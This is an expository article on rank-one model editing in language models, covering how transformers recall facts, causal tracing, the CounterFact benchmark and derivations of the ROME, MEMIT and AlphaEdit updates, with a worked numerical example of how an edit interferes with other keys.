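# Rank-one model editing: whether edited facts override a language model's knowledge or integrate with it

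## How a language model recalls a fact, and what an edit could do to it

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It also learns facts during training, so that after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. Some of what it learns is false or goes out of date. Model editing is the attempt to correct these errors by changing a small part of the network's weights instead of retraining the whole network.

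Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) can change a single fact in a language model by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector, to one of the model's weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME is a locate-and-edit method, which means it picks the weights that seem to hold a fact and rewrites them directly. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are later methods of the same type. In an example on the paper's project page, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in the city of Rome. The edited model then treated the tower as a sight in Rome even when the prompt was about travel from Berlin.

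That demonstration does not show what happened to the old association with Paris. The weights may no longer hold it, or they may still hold it while a stronger signal determines the output. It is also unclear whether the model uses the new fact as it uses the facts it learned in training. These are questions for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network and how this produces its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge editing among the ways the field could support AI safety. Investigating these questions requires a picture of how the unedited model arrives at "Paris".

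A fact here consists of a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an object (Paris). The old object is the answer the model gave before the edit, and the new object is the answer the edit installs.

### Inside the transformer

Language models of this type are transformers. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector at each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and every layer then adds two things to it, the output of an attention layer and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For position $i$ and layer $l$:

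$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used for most of the ROME results, has 48 such layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an earlier layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

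Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads. For a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the vector at the given position. Because heads cannot use later positions, the vector at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" cannot depend on "is located in". The information the model gathers at "Tower" therefore has to work for any question about the tower that might follow.

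The MLP works on each position separately. Write $x$ for the residual stream at one position after the layer has added its attention output. The MLP then takes two steps:

$$k = \sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\, \gamma(x)\right), \qquad m = W_{proj}\, k$$

The function $\gamma$ normalizes the input. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, maps it to a longer vector, typically four times the width of the residual stream; the nonlinearity $\sigma$ suppresses the negative entries; and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, maps the result back to the original width. ROME changes $W_{proj}$ in one layer, the edited layer, and nothing else. The vector $k$ that enters $W_{proj}$ is the key, and the vector $m$ that $W_{proj}$ returns for it is the value. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

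### The MLP as a memory

The vocabulary of keys and values comes from a reading of the MLP as a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took it neuron by neuron. Each hidden unit has a row of weights in the first matrix that responds to some pattern in the input, and a vector in the second matrix that the unit adds to the output in proportion to its response:

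$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

They call $k_i$ the keys and $v_i$ the values, with one pair per neuron. They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that produced the strongest response. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while the upper layers had more keys for topics, such as television shows.

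The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of output tokens and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the training passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 upwards the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the large majority of neurons still had no match. A single input also activates hundreds of key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its pairs. A layer's output therefore combines many pairs, and one should not expect to find a single "Paris neuron" that can be switched off.

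Meng and colleagues therefore dropped the neuron-by-neuron view and treated the whole matrix $W_{proj}$ as a linear associative memory. Such a matrix stores many key-value pairs by mapping each key vector approximately to its value vector, with every pair spread across all the weights. On this view, the key for "Eiffel Tower" is a pattern of activity over thousands of hidden units, and an edit changes the matrix so that this pattern produces a different value.

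### Three steps from subject to object

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how the right item gets from the MLPs, which can act as memories, to the answer. The study used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

They first stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), and measured the change in the probability of the answer. It fell by up to 60% when the window was in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

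They used the logit lens to examine what the subject's vector contains by then. This technique decodes a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final one, producing a ranking of tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". The logit lens takes little compute and often gives striking results, but it assumes that intermediate layers encode information in the same way as the last layer. The near-zero match rates in the lower layers of the 2020 study suggest that they may not. Even if "Paris" is missing from the top of the ranking, the vector may still carry that information in another form. Later layers may also make no use of a token that does rank near the top.

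Geva, Bastings and colleagues quantified these rankings by counting how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's raw token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of the information in the vector. When the researchers knocked out MLP and attention outputs in turn, the early MLP layers appeared to be the main source.

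The account has three steps, which would run as follows for the Eiffel Tower. At "Tower", the early MLP layers enrich the vector with associations of the whole name, which would include Paris, France, iron and tourism. Separately, "is located in" shapes the vector at the last position so that it encodes that a place should come next. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the fitting attribute from the enriched vector at "Tower", and the model outputs "Paris".

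A ROME edit acts only on the enrichment step, by altering what one MLP layer adds at the last subject token. The later layers, including the attention heads that extract the attribute, keep their original weights. This matters because, according to the 2023 study, those heads often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their own parameters. If one of them maps the Eiffel Tower to Paris, that mapping remains after any change to an MLP.

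The account also has gaps. Extraction by attention heads showed up in only about 70% of the predictions, and both models come from the GPT family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main measurements on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models relied heavily on early MLP layers, as expected, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model the early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs did. The DeepSeek model was distilled into a Qwen network, so this is probably a single exception. For Qwen-type models, at least, it is doubtful that an MLP is the main place where the subject's facts enter.

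### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by means of causal tracing, a method that corrupts the subject in a prompt and then restores single internal states to see which of them bring the right answer back. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter records every internal vector. In the corrupted run, random noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, makes the subject hard to identify. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one position and one layer the experimenter puts the clean vector back and lets the computation continue from there. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it wins back:

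$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct object $o$ in the corrupted run.

They ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% under noise. Strong effects appeared at two sites. The late site is in the last layers at the last position, where an effect is expected because the answer has to be there by then. The early site is in the middle layers at the last subject token, where restoring a single residual-stream vector at layer 15 raised the correct object's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

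Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to find out which component was responsible. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention, while at the late site attention mattered more. In a further test, they restored a low-layer vector at the subject but froze the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state, and most of the benefit disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs had no comparable effect.

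In their comparison of MLPs with attention, Meng and colleagues got the 6.6 points for MLPs by restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. Restoring one MLP layer's output did almost nothing, and they concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers. ROME nevertheless edits a single layer. If ten layers each contribute some of the evidence for Paris, nine still do after the edit. The edited layer's new output must outweigh theirs, unless it also changes what the later layers add.

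Some subjects are also exceptions to the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", although ROME always acts at the last subject token. Researchers also dispute whether a strong trace at a layer means that layer is the right one to edit.

Causal tracing is one use of a more general technique called activation patching, in which researchers run a model twice under different conditions, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. The two runs can use different prompts, as in causal tracing, or different versions of the same model. To study an edit, researchers can copy the vector at "Tower" from the edited model into the original and check whether the original now answers "Rome". If it does, the vector is enough to produce that answer in an otherwise unedited network. Testing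 whether the vector is also necessary requires removing it, as the attention-cutting experiments did with connections.

### CounterFact and its three scores

Most tests of editing use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false object, so an edit cannot succeed merely by strengthening an output that was already likely. Each record contains the prompt to edit, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old object is correct. If the edited fact is the Eiffel Tower's location, one neighbouring subject might be the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris.

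Three scores follow from this, each a percentage of cases. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt: the new object is more probable than the old one. Generalization is the same comparison on the paraphrases. Specificity covers the neighbours and reverses the comparison, because there the old object should remain the more probable. On GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 records, Meng and colleagues reported:

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
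|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning (ordinary further training on the new fact) lose either specificity or generalization, while ROME loses little of either. According to the project page, an edit to attention at the late site achieved fair efficacy and specificity but failed completely on paraphrases. A model can evidently output a new object for one wording and no other.

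But all three scores compare two probabilities at the output, so an edit that erased Paris would score the same as one that left Paris in place and made the false answer more probable. The first row of the table also shows that, before any edit, the false object was already the more probable one in 22.2% of the records. In those cases the model did not know the true fact in any useful sense, so it makes little sense to ask whether an edit removed it. A study of what survives an edit should start from facts the model gets right, as the causal tracing experiment did.

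CounterFact also has prompts that invite longer texts, and in some of the results the model seems to integrate the edited fact with its other knowledge. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it credited him with the first vaccine. But after an edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents are from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. Even the Loch Lomond sentence doesn't require inference about geography, because a vector that points strongly towards "Scotland" will raise the probability of Scottish names in general.

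### Overwrite, override, integrate

An edit overwrites a fact if it removes the stored association that produced the old object. It overrides the fact if it adds a signal that determines the output while whatever produced the old object remains in the model. The model integrates the new fact if it stores it, retrieves it and uses it in inference as it does a fact learned in training. These are better treated as three separate questions than as grades of success, because an edit could erase Paris and leave "Rome" as an isolated response with no consequences, or it could leave Paris in the weights and still produce a "Rome" that the rest of the network uses normally.

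If the old association survived the edit, the old object should return when the edit's signal is weak or absent, for instance under a prompt that does not trigger the edited key, or after an intervention that blocks the edited layer's contribution. Subtracting the exact update from the weights is not a valid test, because the subtraction itself puts the old information back even if the edit had erased it. A sensible control is a model that never learned the fact, since it could still guess "Paris" for anything with a French name. A successful recovery shows that the association survived, but a failed attempt does not show that it was erased, because another method might still find it.

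Repeating the experiments of Geva, Bastings and colleagues on the edited model would test whether it recalls the new object through the existing path. If it does, "Rome" should depend on the same transfer from the last subject token to the last position, in the same layers and through the same heads that extracted "Paris" before the edit. Alternatively, the edited layer may write a vector so strongly tilted towards "Rome" that the model favours the word whatever the relation. "Rome" should then also become more probable after prompts where it doesn't fit, such as "The Eiffel Tower was designed by".

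If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and visitors would take different trains to reach it. Such facts, which should change if the edited fact were true, are called ripple effects. Testing for them requires prompts whose answers follow from the new fact and aren't just words that often appear near "Rome". It also requires a baseline, because models fail at some inferences from facts they learned in training. For example, Meng and colleagues note that a ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". They interpret this as the model storing the two statements separately. If this also holds for trained facts, a failure to reverse an edited fact is not evidence against integration, and the edited fact should be compared with a fact of the same kind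 that the model learned in training.

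## What the rank-one update does to the weights

ROME turns a request such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" into two vectors. The key $k_*$ represents the subject, and the value $v_*$ is what the edited layer should return for it. A closed-form formula then gives the change to the weights, so we can derive much about an edit before experimenting on the edited model.

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edit layer 18, which is at the centre of the MLP effect in their causal traces. Here $W$ is the second matrix of that layer's MLP, $W_{proj}$, and $W'$ is the same matrix after the edit.

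### The key

To obtain $k_*$, Meng and colleagues let the model generate 50 short random texts: twenty of two tokens, twenty of five and ten of ten. They append the subject's name to each text, run the model, and record the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token. The key is the average of these vectors:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

where $x_j$ is a random prefix and $s$ the subject. They average because the vector at "Tower" depends on whatever comes before it, and an edit tied to one context might fail in another.

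All these texts stop at the subject, so $k_*$ contains nothing about the relation. The edited layer will return roughly $v_*$ for the tower whether the prompt goes on to mention its city, its designer or its height. If the relation comes first, as in "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower", the vector at "Tower" can contain information about it, and the prompt's key may then lie further from $k_*$.

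### The value

Finding $v_*$ takes an optimization. Meng and colleagues freeze all the weights and replace the MLP output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$. They let the unchanged downstream layers run, then adjust $z$ by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o_* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\!\left(P_{m:=z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right)$$

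Here $p$ is the prompt to edit, $o_*$ is the new object, and $m:=z$ means the model is run with the trial vector $z$ in place. The sum falls as "Rome" becomes more probable after the prompt across all the prefixes. The other term is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ after a second prompt, $p'$, of the form "The Eiffel Tower is a".

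The KL term is meant to ensure that the model still treats the tower as a tower after the edit changes its location. It doesn't always succeed. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that the company had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this change in what the model takes the subject to be "essence drift".

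The KL term also covers only one prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is a". The loss doesn't include the tower's height or designer, so the optimization protects those facts only to the extent that they depend on the same features as the model's predictions after that prompt. The KL term does little to tie "Rome" to the right relation, either. "Rome" is unlikely to follow "is a" anyway, so a vector that makes the model name Rome wherever a proper noun fits would incur little penalty.

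The optimization runs for at most 25 steps and stops early once the loss falls to 0.05. Neither term of the loss can be negative, so at that point the new object's probability, as a geometric mean over the prefixes, is at least $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95%. Correct objects in the causal tracing experiment had an average probability of only 27.0%, so ROME's target is much higher than the typical probability for a fact the model learned in training.

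### The update

With $k_*$ and $v_*$ fixed, the remaining problem is to find a matrix that maps one to the other and otherwise behaves as much like $W$ as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. On the associative-memory view, training has left $W$ as the matrix with the smallest total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

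$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The edited matrix should minimize the same error under one constraint:

$$\min_{W'} \tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

This is a textbook case of least squares with an equality constraint, and a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ solves it. The Lagrangian is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top (W'k_* - v_*)$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

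$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Now subtract the equation for $W$. The unknown values $V$ drop out. With $C = KK^\top$, which is symmetric, and provided that $C$ has an inverse,

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the constraint yields $\Lambda$. The result is the ROME update:

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad r = v_* - Wk_*$$

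The residual $r$ is the difference between what the layer should return for $k_*$ and what it returned before the edit.

The formula depends on the layer's stored keys only through $C$, their uncentred covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of hidden units is active together. The keys themselves are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ once from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit. Summing or averaging over the samples gives the same update, because a constant factor in $C$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

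One might object that a language model learns by predicting the next word, so there is no reason for $W$ to be the least-squares solution for any set of pairs. The update doesn't depend on this assumption, however. Minimizing $\|(W' - W)K\|^2$, the total squared change in the layer's outputs for the old keys, under the same constraint leads to the same formula. Whatever $W$ stores, then, ROME finds the smallest disturbance of the layer's outputs on the sampled text that still maps $k_*$ to $v_*$. (The original code departed from the formula in its use of the key, and a corrected version, r-ROME, avoids some of the single edits that break a model.)

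### The effect on other keys

The output for any other key $k$ follows from multiplying the update by it:

$$W'k - Wk = r \cdot \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The update shifts the layer's output for every key along the same vector $r$, and only the size and sign of the shift differ. The interference coefficient is the multiple of $r$ added to a key's output, and it equals 1 for $k_*$. If the key for the Louvre has a coefficient of 0.3, the layer's output for the Louvre moves by 30% of the vector fitted to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

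A two-dimensional example shows how the coefficient behaves. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer returns $Wk_* = (1,0)$ before the edit, so $r = (-1, 3)$. The inverse of $C$ is $\tfrac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$, which gives $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Dividing one by the other leaves the row $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$, and therefore

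$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac{1}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.5\\ 3 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Dot product with $k_*$ | Output before | Output after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | $r$ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | $-0.5\,r$ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) | $0.5\,r$ |
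| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 |

Because the update depends on $C$, it changes the output for the key (0, 1), which is orthogonal to $k_*$, but not for (1, 2), which overlaps with $k_*$. For example, this $C$ results if the layer stores the three keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An update that ignored $C$ and used the row $k_*^\top / k_*^\top k_*$ would leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged but shift the output for (1, 1) by all of $r$. ROME shifts both outputs by half of $r$, in opposite directions. Since the errors are squared, two half-size shifts produce half the total error of one full shift, reducing the total for these two keys from 10 to 5. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the version without $C$ as ROME's formula, but it is a different update with different side effects.

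An edit to one key affects another if the two still overlap after the inverse covariance down-weights the directions that many keys share. Ordinary similarity between the keys is therefore a poor guide to whether the edit will affect both.

The least-squares property also applies only to the total squared shift across the stored keys, so individual keys can still move a long way. A key in a direction that is rare in the Wikipedia sample contributes little to $C$, and the update can shift it far while adding little to the total. In the example, the key (1, −1) moves by $1.5\,r$, which is further than the edited key itself. Real keys can't have large negative entries, because the nonlinearity suppresses them, but the same can happen in any rare direction. The squared shifts of the stored keys sum to $\|r\|^2 / (k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. An edit is therefore more disruptive if its residual is long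 or if its key lies in a direction common among the sampled keys.

The update is most likely to disturb other facts about the edited subject. Prompts about the tower's height or designer produce nearly the same key at "Tower" as prompts about its location, so their coefficient is close to 1. Whether the model still recalls those facts depends on what $v_*$ contains and how later layers process it.

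### Replacement at one layer

To see what becomes of the old output, write $u = C^{-1}k_* / (k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$ and regroup the update:

$$W' = W\left(I - k_* u^\top\right) + v_* u^\top$$

For the key $k_*$, the first term returns zero and the second returns $v_*$, so the edit entirely replaces the old output at this layer with the new one. This is the strongest argument for calling ROME an overwrite, but it is far from enough to show that the association with Paris is gone.

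No actual prompt produces exactly $k_*$, which is an average over 50 contexts. One can split any real key into $k = \alpha k_* + e$, where $\alpha$ is its interference coefficient and $e$ a remainder with $u^\top e = 0$. The edited layer then returns

$$W'k = \alpha v_* + We$$

The old weights still act on the remainder, $e$. If $e$ also partly identifies the Eiffel Tower, then $We$ may still point towards Paris. The algebra doesn't determine whether this happens, but Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, often recovered the original object after removing the largest components of the edited matrix.

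Even when the replacement is exact, $v_*$ can still contain support for Paris. Suppose that, in the example, the first coordinate of the layer's output raises the score of "Paris" and the second raises the score of "Rome", and that the model turns the two scores into probabilities with a softmax. The values (0, 3) and (1, 4) both put Rome three points ahead, but (0, 3) overwrites at this layer by removing the support for Paris, while (1, 4) keeps all of that support and overrides it. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both values give the same output probabilities, and nothing in the loss for $v_*$ favours one over the other except a small weight decay.

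Layers 0 to 17 give the same outputs as before for every prompt, including whatever their MLPs add about Paris. The later layers keep their weights but receive a different input at "Tower", and the formula doesn't determine how they respond. A later MLP might stop adding Paris because the vector no longer resembles the one it responded to in training, or it might keep adding Paris.

The way ROME finds $v_*$ settles part of the question about integration in advance. During the optimization, ROME inserts the trial vector only at the last subject token. Unless the subject ends the prompt, the vector can influence the last position only through attention in the later layers, so gradient descent fits $v_*$ to those layers. The finished edit also shifts the edited layer's output at every other position whose key has a non-zero coefficient, possibly including the last position, but ROME doesn't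 account for these shifts when optimizing $v_*$. Evidence that the edited answer travels from the last subject token to the last position through attention would largely reflect what the optimization built in. It would be more informative to learn which heads extract "Rome" and whether they do so only for prompts about location.

A successful edit is weak evidence about where the model had stored the old fact. The optimization searches for any vector that produces the new object, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a rank-one edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

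### The original scores on GPT-2 XL

ROME's success rates on CounterFact measure only how often one object is more probable than the other. Meng and colleagues also reported the average margin between the two probabilities, in percentage points. The margin is the new object's probability minus the old one's on the edited prompt and the paraphrases, and the reverse on the neighbouring subjects. MEND, one of the methods they compared, trains an auxiliary network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change of weights.

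| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | −4.8 | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 98.8 | 46.6 | −6.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 91.5 | 28.9 | 3.5 |
| MEND | 70.9 | 12.2 | −11.6 |
| ROME | 97.9 | 62.7 | 4.2 |

Before the edit, the true object's probability exceeds the new object's by an average of only 4.8 percentage points. After a ROME edit, the new object leads by 97.9 points, so its own probability must average at least 97.9%. This is expected given the stopping rule for $v_*$. The model therefore assigns an edited fact a higher probability than it assigns most learned facts. This can distort any comparison between the two, because an edited fact may beat a rival answer in a test due to its unusually strong signal.

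On paraphrases, the margin falls to 62.7 points, although the success rate barely drops. The scores can't distinguish between two possible reasons for the smaller margin. One, suggested by the interference formula, is that different text before the subject changes the key and may bring the coefficient below 1. The other is that the downstream layers respond less strongly to $v_*$ when the relation is worded differently.

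For neighbouring subjects, the margin shrinks only from 5.0 to 4.2. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because their internal vectors lie close to the edited subject's, so a linear edit is more likely to affect them. Testing unrelated facts can miss damage to nearby subjects. In zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, the specificity test uses an unrelated fact picked at random, and the score was 24.2% both before editing and after ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 23.2% but nearly halved specificity on CounterFact's neighbours. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts always concern other subjects, so they don't measure damage to the edited subject's remaining facts, which the algebra implies are the most exposed.

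On zsRE, where the inserted facts are true, ROME reached 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% on paraphrases. A version of MEND trained on zsRE questions scored 99.3% on paraphrases. Meng and colleagues concluded that it is not hard to insert an association that the model can regurgitate, and this was part of why they created CounterFact.

Across many combinations of layer and token, ROME edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact than text from capped fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. ROME's automatic fluency score was close to the unedited model's (621.9 against 626.6), so that measure apparently missed some of the damage.

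All of these figures are for editing one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not intend it for large-scale use.

### MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, drops the hard constraint. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys and those of $M_1$ the values they should return. MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the old and the new pairs together, and the same steps as before lead to

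$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^\top\right]$$

The factor $\lambda$ (not the $\lambda$ that weights the KL term in ROME's loss) sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones, and is typically 15,000. In ROME a constant factor in the covariance cancels, but here it determines the strength of the edit.

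The case of a single fact in a single layer makes the comparison with ROME exact. A standard identity for the inverse (Sherman–Morrison) turns the shift of any key into

$$\Delta k = r \cdot \frac{k^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}$$

MEMIT's update differs from ROME's only by the 1 in the denominator, which shrinks all the shifts by the same proportion, including the one at $k_*$. With the worked example's numbers and $C_0 = C$, the output for $k_*$ moves by $0.4\,r$, from (1, 0) to (0.6, 1.2). The output for the key (0, 1) shifts by only $-0.2\,r$, and the output for (1, 2) still doesn't move. MEMIT reduces interference by making a weaker edit, so part of the old output remains at any one layer by design.

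In small batches, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific, a trade-off that Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's hard constraint. MEMIT scales better. On GPT-J, it inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits with 98.9% efficacy and 73.7% specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity for the unedited model.

When many facts are edited together, the output for a key shifts by a weighted sum of all the residuals. The output for the Louvre might move a little towards Rome because of one edit and a little towards Glasgow because of another. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlaps among the new keys, so edits in the same batch interfere less with one another.

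MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, which in GPT-J runs from layer 3 to layer 8. Gradient descent first finds a vector $\delta$ that produces the new object when added to the residual stream at the last subject token in the final layer of the range, $L$. The target for that position is $z = h^L + \delta$. MEMIT then works through the layers in ascending order, and layer $l$ receives the residual

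$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 takes all that is left. These are equal portions, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) points out; that paper still uses MEMIT as its representative locate-and-edit method. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next ones, so the algorithm recomputes the keys and the remaining gap after every layer. If one layer closes less than its share, the following ones make up some of the shortfall. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps this procedure for models that fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next word.

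The causal traces suggested that many layers contribute to a fact, and MEMIT fits that finding better than ROME does. However, the algebra does not show that MEMIT removes more of the old fact. Each edited layer returns its old output plus a share of $\delta$, which comes from the same kind of optimization as $v_*$ and may either cancel the evidence for Paris or outweigh it.

### AlphaEdit

MEMIT and ROME both limit interference on average. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to eliminate it for a chosen set of keys. Let $K_0$ hold the keys to preserve, which they take from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Its null space consists of the directions orthogonal to every one of these keys. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keeps those whose eigenvalue is practically zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$.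 For any update $\Delta$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

because $PK_0 = 0$. The outputs for the preserved keys cannot change, so the method needs no penalty for disturbing them. It minimizes the error on the new facts, plus a penalty on the size of the update and another on changes at the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

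For a single fact with no earlier edits this reduces to a shift of the same form as before, with $P$ in the place of the inverse covariance:

| Method (one fact, one layer) | Interference coefficient |
|---|---|
| ROME | $k^\top C^{-1}k_* \,/\, k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ |
| MEMIT | $k^\top C_0^{-1}k_* \,/\, (1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*)$ |
| AlphaEdit | $k^\top P k_* \,/\, (1 + k_*^\top P k_*)$ |

The coefficient is zero whenever $Pk = 0$, which holds for every preserved key. However, only the part of $k_*$ inside the null space can contribute to the edit. In the worked example, the eigenvalues of $C$ are 1 and 3, so the null space contains only the zero vector, $P$ is zero, and AlphaEdit can't change anything. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in a real layer either, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero. This allows edits but makes the guarantee approximate.

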